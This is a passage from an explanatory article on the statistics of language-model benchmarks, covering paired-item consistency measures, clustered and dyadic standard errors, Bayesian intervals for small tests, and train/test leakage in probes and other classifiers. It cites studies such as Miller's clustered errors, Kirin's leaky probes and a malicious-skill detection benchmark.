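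Suppose a model gets *r* items right on a test of *n* pairs. There are C(2*n*, *r*) ways to choose which items those are, where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things out of *x*. The number of ways that leave exactly *c* pairs wholly right is

C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *r* − 2*c*) × 2^(*r* − 2*c*).

The first factor is the number of ways to choose the pairs with both items right. The second is the number of ways to place the remaining right answers in other pairs, one per pair, and the third is the number of ways to choose which item in each of those pairs is right. Dividing the product by C(2*n*, *r*) gives the probability that exactly *c* pairs have both items right. Relative consistency is the probability of getting the observed number of such pairs or fewer.

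Johnson and Marasović compare two imaginary models on 100 pairs. The first has an item accuracy of 65% and a pair accuracy of 45%, and the second has 75% and 55%. The second is better on both counts, but its relative consistency is only 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first. Given their item accuracies, the first model gets both items in a pair right more often than expected by chance, and the second slightly less often than expected. A user who wants the best model would choose the second, but a researcher who wants to know which training method encourages consistent answers would draw a different conclusion.

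Johnson and Marasović also reanalysed results from the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues, where two systems had similar pair accuracy but very different relative consistency. A program that analyses the grammar of sentences had a pair accuracy of 17.3% and a relative consistency close to zero. Its item accuracy was 55.3%, so its pair accuracy would have been 31% if its errors had been independent. A reading-comprehension model, tested on a different test, ROPES, had a pair accuracy of 17.6% and a relative consistency of 97.8%, with an item accuracy of only 40.1%. The comparison is approximate, because Johnson and Marasović had to assume that accuracy on the full original test also held for the items that Gardner and colleagues had edited.

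Relative consistency indicates whether right answers cluster in pairs more than chance allows, but it doesn't measure how strongly they cluster, as φ does. It also depends on the number of pairs, so on a large test even a modest departure from independence pushes it to 0% or 100%. Johnson and Marasović computed it for three training methods that other researchers had compared on 844 pairs from ROPES. All three scored 100%, although φ was about 0.40 for the standard method and 0.34 for the most accurate one.

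The other weakness, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge, is the assumption that all items are equally hard. Suppose a model gets every item right in an easy half of the pairs and guesses independently on each item in the rest. Its item accuracy is 75% and its pair accuracy is 62.5%, so φ is 1/3. This clustering comes entirely from mixing easy and hard pairs, because errors within each half are independent. φ has the same limitation, so neither measure alone can show that a model treats related items consistently.

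### High accuracy leaves little room

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) goes further and concludes that pair accuracy is largely redundant. The study tested four commercial language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each model labelled 3,728 statements from HateCheck as hateful or not, and about 4,880 film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues as positive or negative, giving a reason for each label.

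The film reviews form 2,438 opposite-label pairs. Wang and Song used HateCheck's links between related statements to form another 600 opposite-label pairs and 1,446 same-label pairs. For each set of pairs, they multiplied the accuracy on the original items by the accuracy on the edited ones and compared the product with the observed pair accuracy. The two never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points. DeepSeek Flash, for example, got 95.5% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones right. The product is 87.9%, and its pair accuracy was 87.7%.

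φ told a different story on some of the same data. On film reviews it was between −0.10 and 0.10, but for Hy4 on the same-label HateCheck pairs it was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.72. For MiniMax on those pairs it was 0.33, though with an interval from 0.00 to 0.62.

Paired items can be strongly correlated even when pair accuracy is barely above the product of the two item accuracies. When both items are equally hard, the difference equals φ × *a*(1 − *a*), where φ is the correlation and *a* is the accuracy on each item. Hy4's pair accuracy was 0.7 points above the product, which with a φ of 0.55 implies an item accuracy of nearly 99% on these pairs. The models made so few errors that pair accuracy could hardly differ from what independence predicts.

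The correlation is much clearer in the errors. If Hy4's errors were independent, it would get both items wrong in fewer than one of the 1,446 same-label pairs on average, but the published figures imply about ten. Each of these pairs consists of a statement and a version of it with altered spelling, and Wang and Song found that Hy4 tended to miss hateful statements about women in both spellings.

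This was part of a wider tendency to miss hateful statements about women. On sentences identical except for the group they mentioned, Hy4 missed those about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the average for six other groups. For instance, it classified a statement of dislike for "women like you" as personal, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic lowered the gap only to 6.7 points, and the change was not statistically significant.

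Wang and Song are right that pair accuracy added almost nothing to their results, but their four models had balanced accuracies (which give both labels equal weight) of 92% or more on both datasets. Pair accuracy could add much more for a less accurate model. At an item accuracy of 60%, pair accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

### Predicting which training recipe wins

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides such a case. It tests whether a model can predict the outcome of a machine-learning experiment. Each item describes an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it, and the model must pick the recipe that will perform best. Ren and colleagues found the gold label by running every recipe ten times with different random seeds. They kept an item only if the winning recipe's worst run beat the best run of either of the other two.

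On the main set of 500 items, where guessing scores 33.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 76.4% and Claude Opus 5 76.0%. The best of ten human researchers scored 66.0% on a subset of 50. Ren and colleagues tested whether the models were using the dataset description by building pairs of items that offer the same three recipes for two different datasets.

They drew both datasets in each pair from the same family, gave them the same dimensions, and ran all three recipes on both. They accepted a pair as label-flipped only if each dataset had a clear winner by the ten-run rule and the two winners differed. They found only 52 such pairs in five families of datasets and none in a sixth, even after sampling 13,169 pairs.

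On pairs for which one recipe won on both datasets, models got 81% to 95% of the items right. On the label-flipped pairs, the four models tested got 46% to 50% right, which is above the 33.3% chance level. But they picked a different recipe for the second dataset in only 6% to 23% of pairs, so item accuracy alone could overstate how well they predicted the effect of the dataset. Claude Opus 5 was right about the first dataset in 28 pairs, and in five of those it was also right about the second. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about the first dataset in 27 pairs, and in one of those it was also right about the second.

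Ren and colleagues then tested more models on 25 further label-flipped pairs, on which a solver that ignores the dataset cannot score above 50%.

| | Item accuracy | Same recipe for both datasets | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 84% | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 76% | 12% | 72% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48% | 88% | 4% | 88% | 8% |
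| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | 96% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 80% | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| Independent guessing | 33% | 33% | 11% | 44% | 44% |

Claude Opus 5 behaved like Model A on the pairs that Model A cannot separate. It chose the same recipe for both datasets in all 25 pairs, and in 24 of them that recipe won on one of the two datasets. Its choices evidently reflected some information about the recipes, because it nearly always avoided the one that won on neither dataset. This raised its item accuracy to 48%, well above chance, although it never got both datasets in a pair right.

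Four of the models in the table have an item accuracy of 48%, but their pair accuracies range from 0% to 12%. That is a difference of three pairs out of 25, which is too small to rank the models. There is much stronger evidence that they seldom adjust their choice to the dataset, since guessing on each item independently would produce the same choice in only a third of pairs.

The acceptance rule also limits what these results can show about ordinary experiments, because it selects rare cases in which a change of dataset reverses a decisive result. A model that ignores the dataset would do badly on all of them, but could still predict most experiments correctly if the same recipe usually wins on similar datasets.

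## How wrong are the error bars when items share a context?

Ordinary error bars can be several times too narrow when many items share a passage, and too wide when items come in opposite-label pairs, because the usual formula leaves out the covariances between items. For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 items, that formula gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If the items cover only 100 passages, and a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, the true standard error may be nearer 2.4 points.

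### What the ordinary formula leaves out

Suppose a model's accuracy on all questions of some kind is *a*, and each item scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The mean score is then *a*. A score is 1 − *a* above the mean with probability *a*, and *a* below it with probability 1 − *a*. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore *a*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)*a*², which simplifies to *a*(1 − *a*).

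The accuracy on a test is the sum of *n* scores divided by *n*. If the scores are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, *na*(1 − *a*). Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of this.

If the scores are not independent, the variance of the sum also includes the covariance of every two scores. This is positive if the two items tend to be right or wrong together, and negative if one tends to be right when the other is wrong. Miller assumes that *clusters*, sets of items that share a context, are independent of one another. Only covariances within clusters then remain, and he estimates them from the observed scores:

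SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s̄* is the observed accuracy, and the sum covers every pair of different items *i* and *j* in the same cluster, counted once in each order. At an accuracy of 80%, two answers about the same passage contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if both are right, 0.64 if both are wrong, and −0.16 if only one is right. If right answers fall on items at random, these contributions cancel out on average and the two standard errors agree. If the model gets whole passages right or wrong, the sum is large and positive, and each passage counts as a single item.

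Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, RACE-H and MGSM. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, while MGSM contains each mathematics problem in several languages.

| | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

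Correcting for shared passages widens the 95% confidence interval on DROP from about ±0.9 points to ±2.6. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow. The correction hardly matters on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage.

### The design effect

The size of the correction depends on how many items each cluster contains and on how alike the model's results are within it. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), is the correlation between a model's scores on two items from the same cluster. If every cluster has *m* items, each item has *m* − 1 neighbours, and its covariance with each of them is ρ*a*(1 − *a*). Adding these covariances to the ordinary variance multiplies it by

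1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. Dividing the number of items by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score.

A benchmark with 10 questions on each of 100 passages and ρ = 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so its 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 270 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/270), or 2.4 points.

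Writing more questions about the same passages would barely help. With 50 questions per passage, the test would have 5,000 questions but an effective sample size of only 318, and adding more questions could never raise it above 100/0.3, or 333. Adding another 100 passages with ten questions each would double the effective sample size from about 270 to about 540. Even a tiny ρ matters when clusters are very large. With 900 items in each cluster, a ρ of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance.

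Squaring Miller's ratios gives design effects of about 9.3 for DROP, 1.2 for RACE-H and 3.5 for MGSM. DROP's 9,622 questions were therefore equivalent to roughly 1,040 independent ones. If all clusters within a benchmark were the same size, ρ would be about 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. The ρ for DROP is probably too high, because passages with unusually many questions also increase the design effect.

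Automatically generated questions can be much more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, derives an average of 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90, and the whole benchmark provided only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. At 75% accuracy, accounting for the correlation widened the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

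Clustering can also have a negligible effect on error bars. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed data from Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, and allowed for any correlation between judgments of the same prompt. The median standard error did not change, because people rarely reused a prompt.

Asking a model the same question several times also creates a cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The resulting 2,400 responses had a ρ of 0.258 within prompts and an effective sample size of 407. For a single model, Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and treating the average as one score. Repetition reduces only the variance from randomness in the answers, so the variance from the choice of questions remains. In his example, where the probability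 of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the total variance.

### Testlets

Educational testers dealt with questions that share a passage long before language models existed. They call a group of questions about the same material a *testlet*, a term Howard Wainer and Gerald Kiely introduced in 1987. Because testers usually want to compare students, they report a test's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between students.

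One way to estimate a test's reliability is to split it into halves, measure how well they agree, and adjust for their shorter length. But if each passage has questions in both halves, a student who knows about a passage's topic will do well on its questions in both. The halves will then agree better than two tests with different passages would, and the estimate will be too high.

For example, suppose reading ability contributes a variance of 1 to students' scores, familiarity with particular topics contributes 0.25, and random errors on single questions contribute 0.125. Only ability carries over to a test with new passages, so the reliability is 1/1.375, or 0.73. Splitting each passage's questions between the halves counts familiarity as ability and gives an estimate of 1.25/1.375, or 0.91. Testers can avoid this error by keeping each testlet in one half, or by scoring it as a single item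 worth several points.

### When the ordinary error bar is too wide

In a pair, *m* is 2, so the design effect is 1 + ρ. If both items are equally hard, ρ is the within-pair error correlation φ, so the design effect is 1 + φ. The three hypothetical models in the preceding section therefore have different standard errors, even though each got 150 of 200 paired items right.

| | φ | Design effect | Standard error | Effective sample size |
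|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2.5 points | 300 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 4.3 points | 100 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 3.1 points | 200 |

Model A's 200 items are as informative about its item accuracy as 300 independent ones. It gets at least one item right in every pair, so its score in a pair is always one or two. Model B gets either none or both right, so its total varies more from one sample of pairs to another. Miller's formula works unchanged for both models because the products it adds up can be negative.

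The standard error of Model A's pair accuracy is 5 points, twice that of its item accuracy, but the smaller error does not make item accuracy a better measure of ability.

The correction is small for RoBERTa's results on Winograd schemas, described earlier. On the original test, φ was about −0.11, so the standard error falls from 1.8 points to 1.7. On WinoGrande, where φ was about 0.36, it rises from 1.9 to 2.2.

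### Comparing two models on the same items

The design effect for a single score can mislead an analyst comparing models. If two models answer the same questions, a hard passage lowers both scores, and much of its effect disappears when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. *Who Gets Named* warns that for comparisons between models, its design effect of 5.9 "would correct in the wrong direction".

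Miller recommends calculating the difference between the models' scores on each item and applying the clustered formula to these differences. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), frontier models' scores on individual questions typically have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7, so using the differences improves precision substantially.

Clustering still matters if one model's advantage varies from passage to passage. In an invented example from Miller, two models differ by 2.7 points on MGSM, and the clustered standard error of the difference is 1.7 points. The 95% interval includes zero, so the models might be equally good. If the analyst ignored the clusters, the standard error would be about 1.0 and the difference would look significant.

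*DiagnosticIQ* concludes from its wide intervals that it cannot separate the three leading models, which score within one point of each other. Wide individual intervals are not enough to show this, because all the models answered the same questions. The paper's comparison of significance tests is more relevant. These tests give a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. Testing individual questions gave p-values about a third as large as testing whole rules, which made differences look more significant than they were.

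### Clusters without labels

These corrections require the analyst to know which items belong together. Ailem and colleagues looked for connections between items in benchmarks that have no obvious clusters. They recorded how each model did on each item, then shuffled each model's results among the items. If certain items had more similar results across models before shuffling than after, the similarity was unlikely to be due to chance.

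They found clear evidence of such similarity on CommonsenseQA and on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and more mixed evidence on HellaSwag. Similar wording did not explain the similarity on ANLI. But items had similar results when people had given similar explanations for why a model failed, such as an inability to add, so a shared skill can link items that look unrelated.

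However, this test does not show that the ordinary error bars are wrong. Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between questions, so a benchmark of unrelated easy and hard questions could produce the same result. The ordinary formula already allows for those differences if the questions are drawn independently. The evidence that a benchmark's composition affects comparisons between models is more direct. When Ailem and colleagues gave the ANLI items random weights, the top two models changed places in about half of the weightings.

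Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped similar prompts without fixing the number of groups in advance. On four sets of attacks on language models, they found that the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Their method assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every prompt in a group, which may exaggerate the dependence. It also does not always widen the interval; for one model and one kind of attack, it narrowed the ordinary 95% interval from 22% to 40% down to 24% to 28%. They estimate the average over the groups in the test, so the interval does not allow for another test having different groups.

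### When every item is a comparison

In some benchmarks, including TASTE, models compare two objects at a time and each object appears in several comparisons, so the items overlap without forming separate clusters. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) built such comparisons from research papers in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They tested AI systems that comment on papers, assuming that weaker papers should receive more comments.

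They used four measures of quality: citations, conference decisions, reviewers' scores and a combination of the three. For each measure, they chose a group of high-quality papers and a group of low-quality papers, and compared every paper in one group with every paper in the other. A system was right about a pair if it made more comments on the low-quality paper, and a tie counted as half. The most expensive models reviewed ten papers in each group, which gave 100 pairs per measure and 400 in total. Those 400 pairs came from only 74 different papers, because six of the 80 places in the groups went to papers already chosen for another measure.

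The best system, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, judged 83% of the pairs correctly. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 79% to 87%. Nguyen and colleagues accounted for pairs that share a paper and obtained 73% to 91%, about as wide an interval as 67 independent pairs would give.

One unusual paper can affect many results. If a system makes very few comments on a weak paper, it may get all ten of that paper's comparisons wrong. Each pair shares a paper with 18 of the other 99 pairs for the same measure. Grouping the pairs by weak paper would ignore the links through strong papers, and vice versa. Grouping all linked pairs together would leave a single cluster of 100, and Miller's formula would then give a standard error of zero, because the differences from the average add up to zero.

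Nguyen and colleagues also ran the cheaper models on 3,600 pairs from 197 papers. For OpenAIReview with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the interval narrowed from 26 points to 15, a factor of 1.7. This is the reduction one would expect from tripling the number of papers. Nine times as many independent pairs would have cut the interval to a third of its width.

### Resampling objects and formulas for dyadic data

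One remedy is to *bootstrap*, which means to imitate collecting new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. Nguyen and colleagues drew papers rather than pairs. For each measure, they drew a new high-quality group and a new low-quality group from the original ones, allowing the same paper to appear more than once, and recalculated accuracy on all the resulting pairs. They repeated this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the accuracies as the interval.

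This procedure treats a paper that appears under two measures as two unrelated papers, so the intervals may be slightly too narrow. It can also fail on small groups. For reviewers' scores, a simple one-prompt system using DeepSeek-V4-Flash got every pair right across 20 papers. Every resample of those papers therefore also scored 100%, and the interval ran from 100% to 100%.

The other remedy is a formula for *dyadic data*, as social scientists call observations about pairs. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of international conflict, where a change of leader in one country may affect its relations with every other country. For a plain average over *D* comparisons, their formula becomes

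SE² = (1/*D*²) × [Σ *e*² + Σ *e e*′],

where *e* is the score on a comparison minus the average score. The first sum covers all comparisons. The second covers every two different comparisons that have an object in common, counted in both orders. This is Miller's formula with "in the same cluster" replaced by "sharing an object".

Ordinary software can do the calculation. The analyst calculates the clustered variance once for each of the *N* objects, treating the comparisons that involve that object as one cluster and all others as independent. The sum of these results includes the ordinary variance *N* times, so the analyst subtracts it *N* − 1 times.

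In simulations, Aronow and colleagues found that the formula was reliable with about 50 to 100 objects, while methods that ignored the overlap greatly understated the error. Reliability depends on the number of objects, so 20 objects are still a small sample even though they yield 190 comparisons.

### Small benchmarks and hierarchical models

The interval can still be wrong after the standard error is corrected. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. This relies on the *central limit theorem*, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this approximation. For example, FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three.

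The interval clearly fails when a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible accuracies before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. If the prior makes every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely, the 95% interval after 20 right answers is about 84% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula for proportions, has almost the same lower limit.

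Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent items. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well.

They then simulated clustered items, and both the ordinary and the clustered intervals failed on small tests. Only a hierarchical Bayesian model worked at every size. It gives each cluster its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy θ. A parameter *d* controls how close the cluster accuracies are to θ, and ρ equals 1/(1 + *d*). The analyst draws many combinations of θ and *d* from the prior and weights each by how well it predicts the number of right answers in each cluster. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ. It therefore includes any uncertainty about ρ, which a single estimate of ρ would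 leave out.

The comparison favours the Bayesian model because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from that model and its prior. When they also tried data that did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as the usual ones. But the choice of prior matters when there are few clusters. Their prior puts half its weight on a ρ above 0.59, higher than the values implied by Miller's three benchmarks.

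Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual intervals work on large tests, but decline to say how large a test must be. Bayesian methods can become less reliable as tests get larger. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against the bootstrap on small tests, but found that one Bayesian method for comparing two models deteriorated beyond about 125 items.

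Hierarchical models can include more than one level, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within topics. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe the UK AI Security Institute's software for fitting such models in *HiBayES*. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used this software to compare a hierarchical model with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Keller and colleagues fitted related models to the results of 22 language models and obtained narrower intervals than with simpler methods, but their models required more assumptions.

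A bootstrap can also be adapted to small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) resamples people together with all the texts they wrote. It also proposes adding an invented person to the data, which can keep an interval from collapsing to a single point when every real answer is right.

None of these methods can make up for a lack of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that some benchmarks draw their problems from only two to ten sources, too few for clustered standard errors or a cluster bootstrap to be reliable. If all the items come from one source, the data cannot show how much accuracy varies between sources. A Bayesian model will still produce an interval, but the prior will largely determine its width.

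## What happens when a model has already seen an item's partner?

Items that share a context can distort the error bars and also reveal one another's answers. The answers leak when a model is trained on one item and tested on its partner, or when it receives both at once. The score can then be far too high or, if the paired items have opposite labels, far below chance.

### A classifier that copies its neighbour

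Suppose a developer has a large set of paired items, half with the gold label "true" and half with "false". The developer trains a classifier on a random selection of the items and tests it on the rest. The classifier learns nothing about the task and only copies the label of the training item most similar to each test item. Because the two items in a pair are nearly identical, it copies the partner's label whenever the partner is in the training set.

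If a share *t* of all items is in the training set, the classifier copies the partner's label for about the same share of test items. For the rest, it copies an unrelated label, which is right half the time. Its expected accuracy is therefore *t* + (1 − *t*)/2 when partners share a label and (1 − *t*)/2 when they have opposite labels.

| Share of items used for training | Accuracy with same-label pairs | Accuracy with opposite-label pairs |
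|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The classifier has no ability in any of these cases. It would have scored about 50% with either kind of pair if the developer had kept the two items of each pair on the same side of the split. It would also score 50% under the random split if the set contained equal numbers of same-label and opposite-label pairs. The two effects would then cancel out, so the overall score would not reveal the leak.

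Accuracy far below chance can therefore be a sign of leakage. A classifier with no information about the labels scores about 50%, so one that scores 10% on a large test must have some information, and reversing all its answers would raise its score to 90%. A programming error that swaps the labels can also cause low scores, as can testing on one item at a time and training on the rest. If 50 items are true and 50 are false, removing a true one leaves 49 true and 50 false for training, so a classifier that always picks the more common training label gets every item wrong.

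### Probes that scored below chance

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Researchers use probes to find out what information the activations contain.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a passage contradicts what a model remembers. The training data came from NQ-Swap, which stores each example in two versions, one with a contradiction and one without. When Yen split the versions at random between training and test sets, a probe on the model's eighth layer scored 24.4% on the test items. Keeping both versions of an example in the same set raised the score to 56%. Researchers often use such scores to choose which layer to study, and Yen concludes that scores from a leaky split are useless for this.

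Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, describes two leaks in an earlier version of the paper. The data consisted of conversations with two alternative final replies, one of which a person had preferred. One probe classified each reply on its own as preferred or rejected. It scored 21.75%, which Kirin took as evidence that the language model represents preference only as a comparison between replies.

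74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set, with the same conversation and the opposite label. A classifier that only copied the partners' labels would have scored about 13%. When Kirin split the data by pair, the probe scored 54.9%, and Kirin withdrew the argument.

The other probe received the difference between the activations for the two replies. Kirin had entered each pair twice, once as preferred minus rejected and once the other way round, with opposite labels. The random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. Reversing the sign of the input also reverses this probe's prediction, so if it classified one version correctly, it was certain to classify the other correctly too. It scored 84.5%, but only 61.5% after Kirin split the data by pair. The later experiment also used far more data, so the change in split may not account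 for the whole drop.

When paired items share a label, a leak between them can raise the score and be mistaken for success. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports such a leak in a control experiment. A probe had to tell apart two models that differed only in which random, unrelated data they had been fine-tuned on. There should have been little to find, but the probe's AUROC was close to 1. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level. Some activations were exact duplicates, and the probe could match a test item to its copy in the training set. Keeping duplicates on the same side of the train/test split removed the leak.

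### Splitting by cluster

The remedy is to assign whole clusters, rather than single items, to training or testing. In *cross-validation*, researchers divide the data into parts called folds and test on each fold after training on the others, so every cluster must stay within one fold. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with an invented medical dataset with data from both eyes of each patient. Accuracy is 95.0% when the eyes are split at random and 81.5% when each patient's eyes stay together.

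Finding all the links between items takes care. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains probes on stories of eight scenario types and holds out one type at a time, along with all its variants and questions. The stories exist in Chinese and English, so the study also runs the two languages separately to keep a probe from training on the translation of a test story. Kirin recommends checking that no pair has one item in the training set and the other in the test set by counting such pairs.

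The size of the leak depends on the classifier. *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026) tests programs that identify how a person in a newspaper article is related to a place. Grouping the items by document lowered scores by 15 to 37 percentage points. Scores fell most for a method based on decision trees, which can memorise details of particular documents, and least for logistic regression, a simpler method.

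Shared context does not always cause leakage. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected corrupted reasoning in five language models, and many test items were variants of the same problem. Keeping all variants of a problem in the same data split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003.

### Pairs of proteins

Grouping the newspaper items by document leaves another link in place, because the same person or place can appear in several documents. Biologists had met this difficulty years earlier in programs that predict whether two proteins interact. Park and Marcotte, in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (2012), divided the test pairs into three classes:

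- C1: both proteins also appear in the training set, in other pairs.
- C2: only one of them does.
- C3: neither does.

They tested seven prediction methods on yeast and human proteins and found that performance differed significantly between the classes. Under ordinary cross-validation, more than 99% of the test pairs were in C1. But of the roughly 241 million possible pairs of human proteins, 19.2% were in C1, 49.2% in C2 and 31.6% in C3. The usual score therefore reflected performance on a minority of the pairs biologists might want to predict.

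Park and Marcotte attribute the differences partly to some proteins appearing more often in interacting pairs than in non-interacting ones. A program can learn which proteins these are and predict an interaction whenever one of them appears in a pair, without considering the other protein. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* later reported that a new method had an AUROC of 0.82 on the same yeast data in ordinary cross-validation and on C1, but 0.62 on C2 and 0.61 on C3.

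Dunham and Ganapathiraju (2021), in *Benchmark Evaluation of Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction Algorithms*, found that several published methods did worse than control models that used random numbers as features. Random numbers carry no biological information, but they can identify a protein if it keeps the same numbers throughout.

Any benchmark of comparisons between reused objects has the same three classes. To test only on unseen objects, an analyst has to split the objects into a training group and a test group, and discard every comparison across the two groups. Splitting 20 objects into two groups of ten leaves 45 comparisons for training and 45 for testing, and discards the other 100.

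### Which items belong together?

Leakage is common across the sciences. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews of errors in 17 fields and found leakage in every field. It affected 294 papers, which they regard as a lower bound because most reviewers did not check code or data. In research on civil war prediction, they found that leakage explained every claim that complex models were much better than logistic regression.

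Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage. Four arise when researchers fail to separate training and test data, for example by leaving duplicates in both. One arises when a model uses information it should not have, such as whether a patient takes blood-pressure medicine when the task is to predict high blood pressure. The other three arise when the test data do not represent the cases the researchers want to make a claim about. Partners fall under one of these three, *nonindependence between training and test samples*. For example, one study predicted gene mutations from tissue images but had images of the same patients in both sets.

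Kapoor and Narayanan say that leakage usually inflates performance; opposite-label pairs are an exception. The two also say that dependence between training and test data is not leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence. A hospital that wants to monitor its existing patients, for example, may have good reason to test a program on patients who were also in its training data.

Which items should be kept on the same side of a split depends on what the score is meant to show. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested programs that detect malicious "skills", packages of instructions that users install to give an AI agent new abilities. They merged skills from 13 public sources and split them in three ways. With a random split, the best detector they trained had a macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives both labels equal weight, of 0.932. Keeping malicious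 skills with a similar structure on the same side of the split lowered it only to 0.916, but testing on sources absent from the training data lowered it to 0.665.

On the new sources, the detector still caught 95.6% of malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. This drop doesn't measure leakage alone, because sources also differ in writing style, labelling rules and the share of malicious skills. Still, users should expect a score closer to the lower one on skills from new sources.

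### Identical items with opposite labels

Two items with opposite labels may be identical. Kirin's software shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, where the two replies differed. This left 649 of 8,000 test pairs identical, including 34 that had been identical from the start. The probe could not distinguish the replies in these pairs, and the scoring rule counted every such pair as an error. Giving half credit for them raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%.

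Wang and colleagues found 34 skills whose exact text was labeled "malicious" in one place and "benign" in another. A detector that reads only the text will always get one of the two copies wrong. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, learning the first label makes the detector more likely to get the second copy wrong.

They excluded the whole conflict group from the benchmark and kept it for a separate audit. Choosing the more common label, or the one with better evidence, would have meant making a judgment that none of the sources had made. They also point out that a conflict does not show which source is wrong, since the sources define and check their labels differently.

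The exclusion was stricter than necessary, because only three of the 34 texts would have appeared in the benchmark with both labels. The other 31 conflicted only with "benign" labels that Wang and colleagues considered too weak to include. Removing disputed cases can make a test too easy, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out about a study that left out borderline diagnoses of autism. The effect here must be small, because only 37 of 9,777 entries were removed.

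### Many items in one prompt

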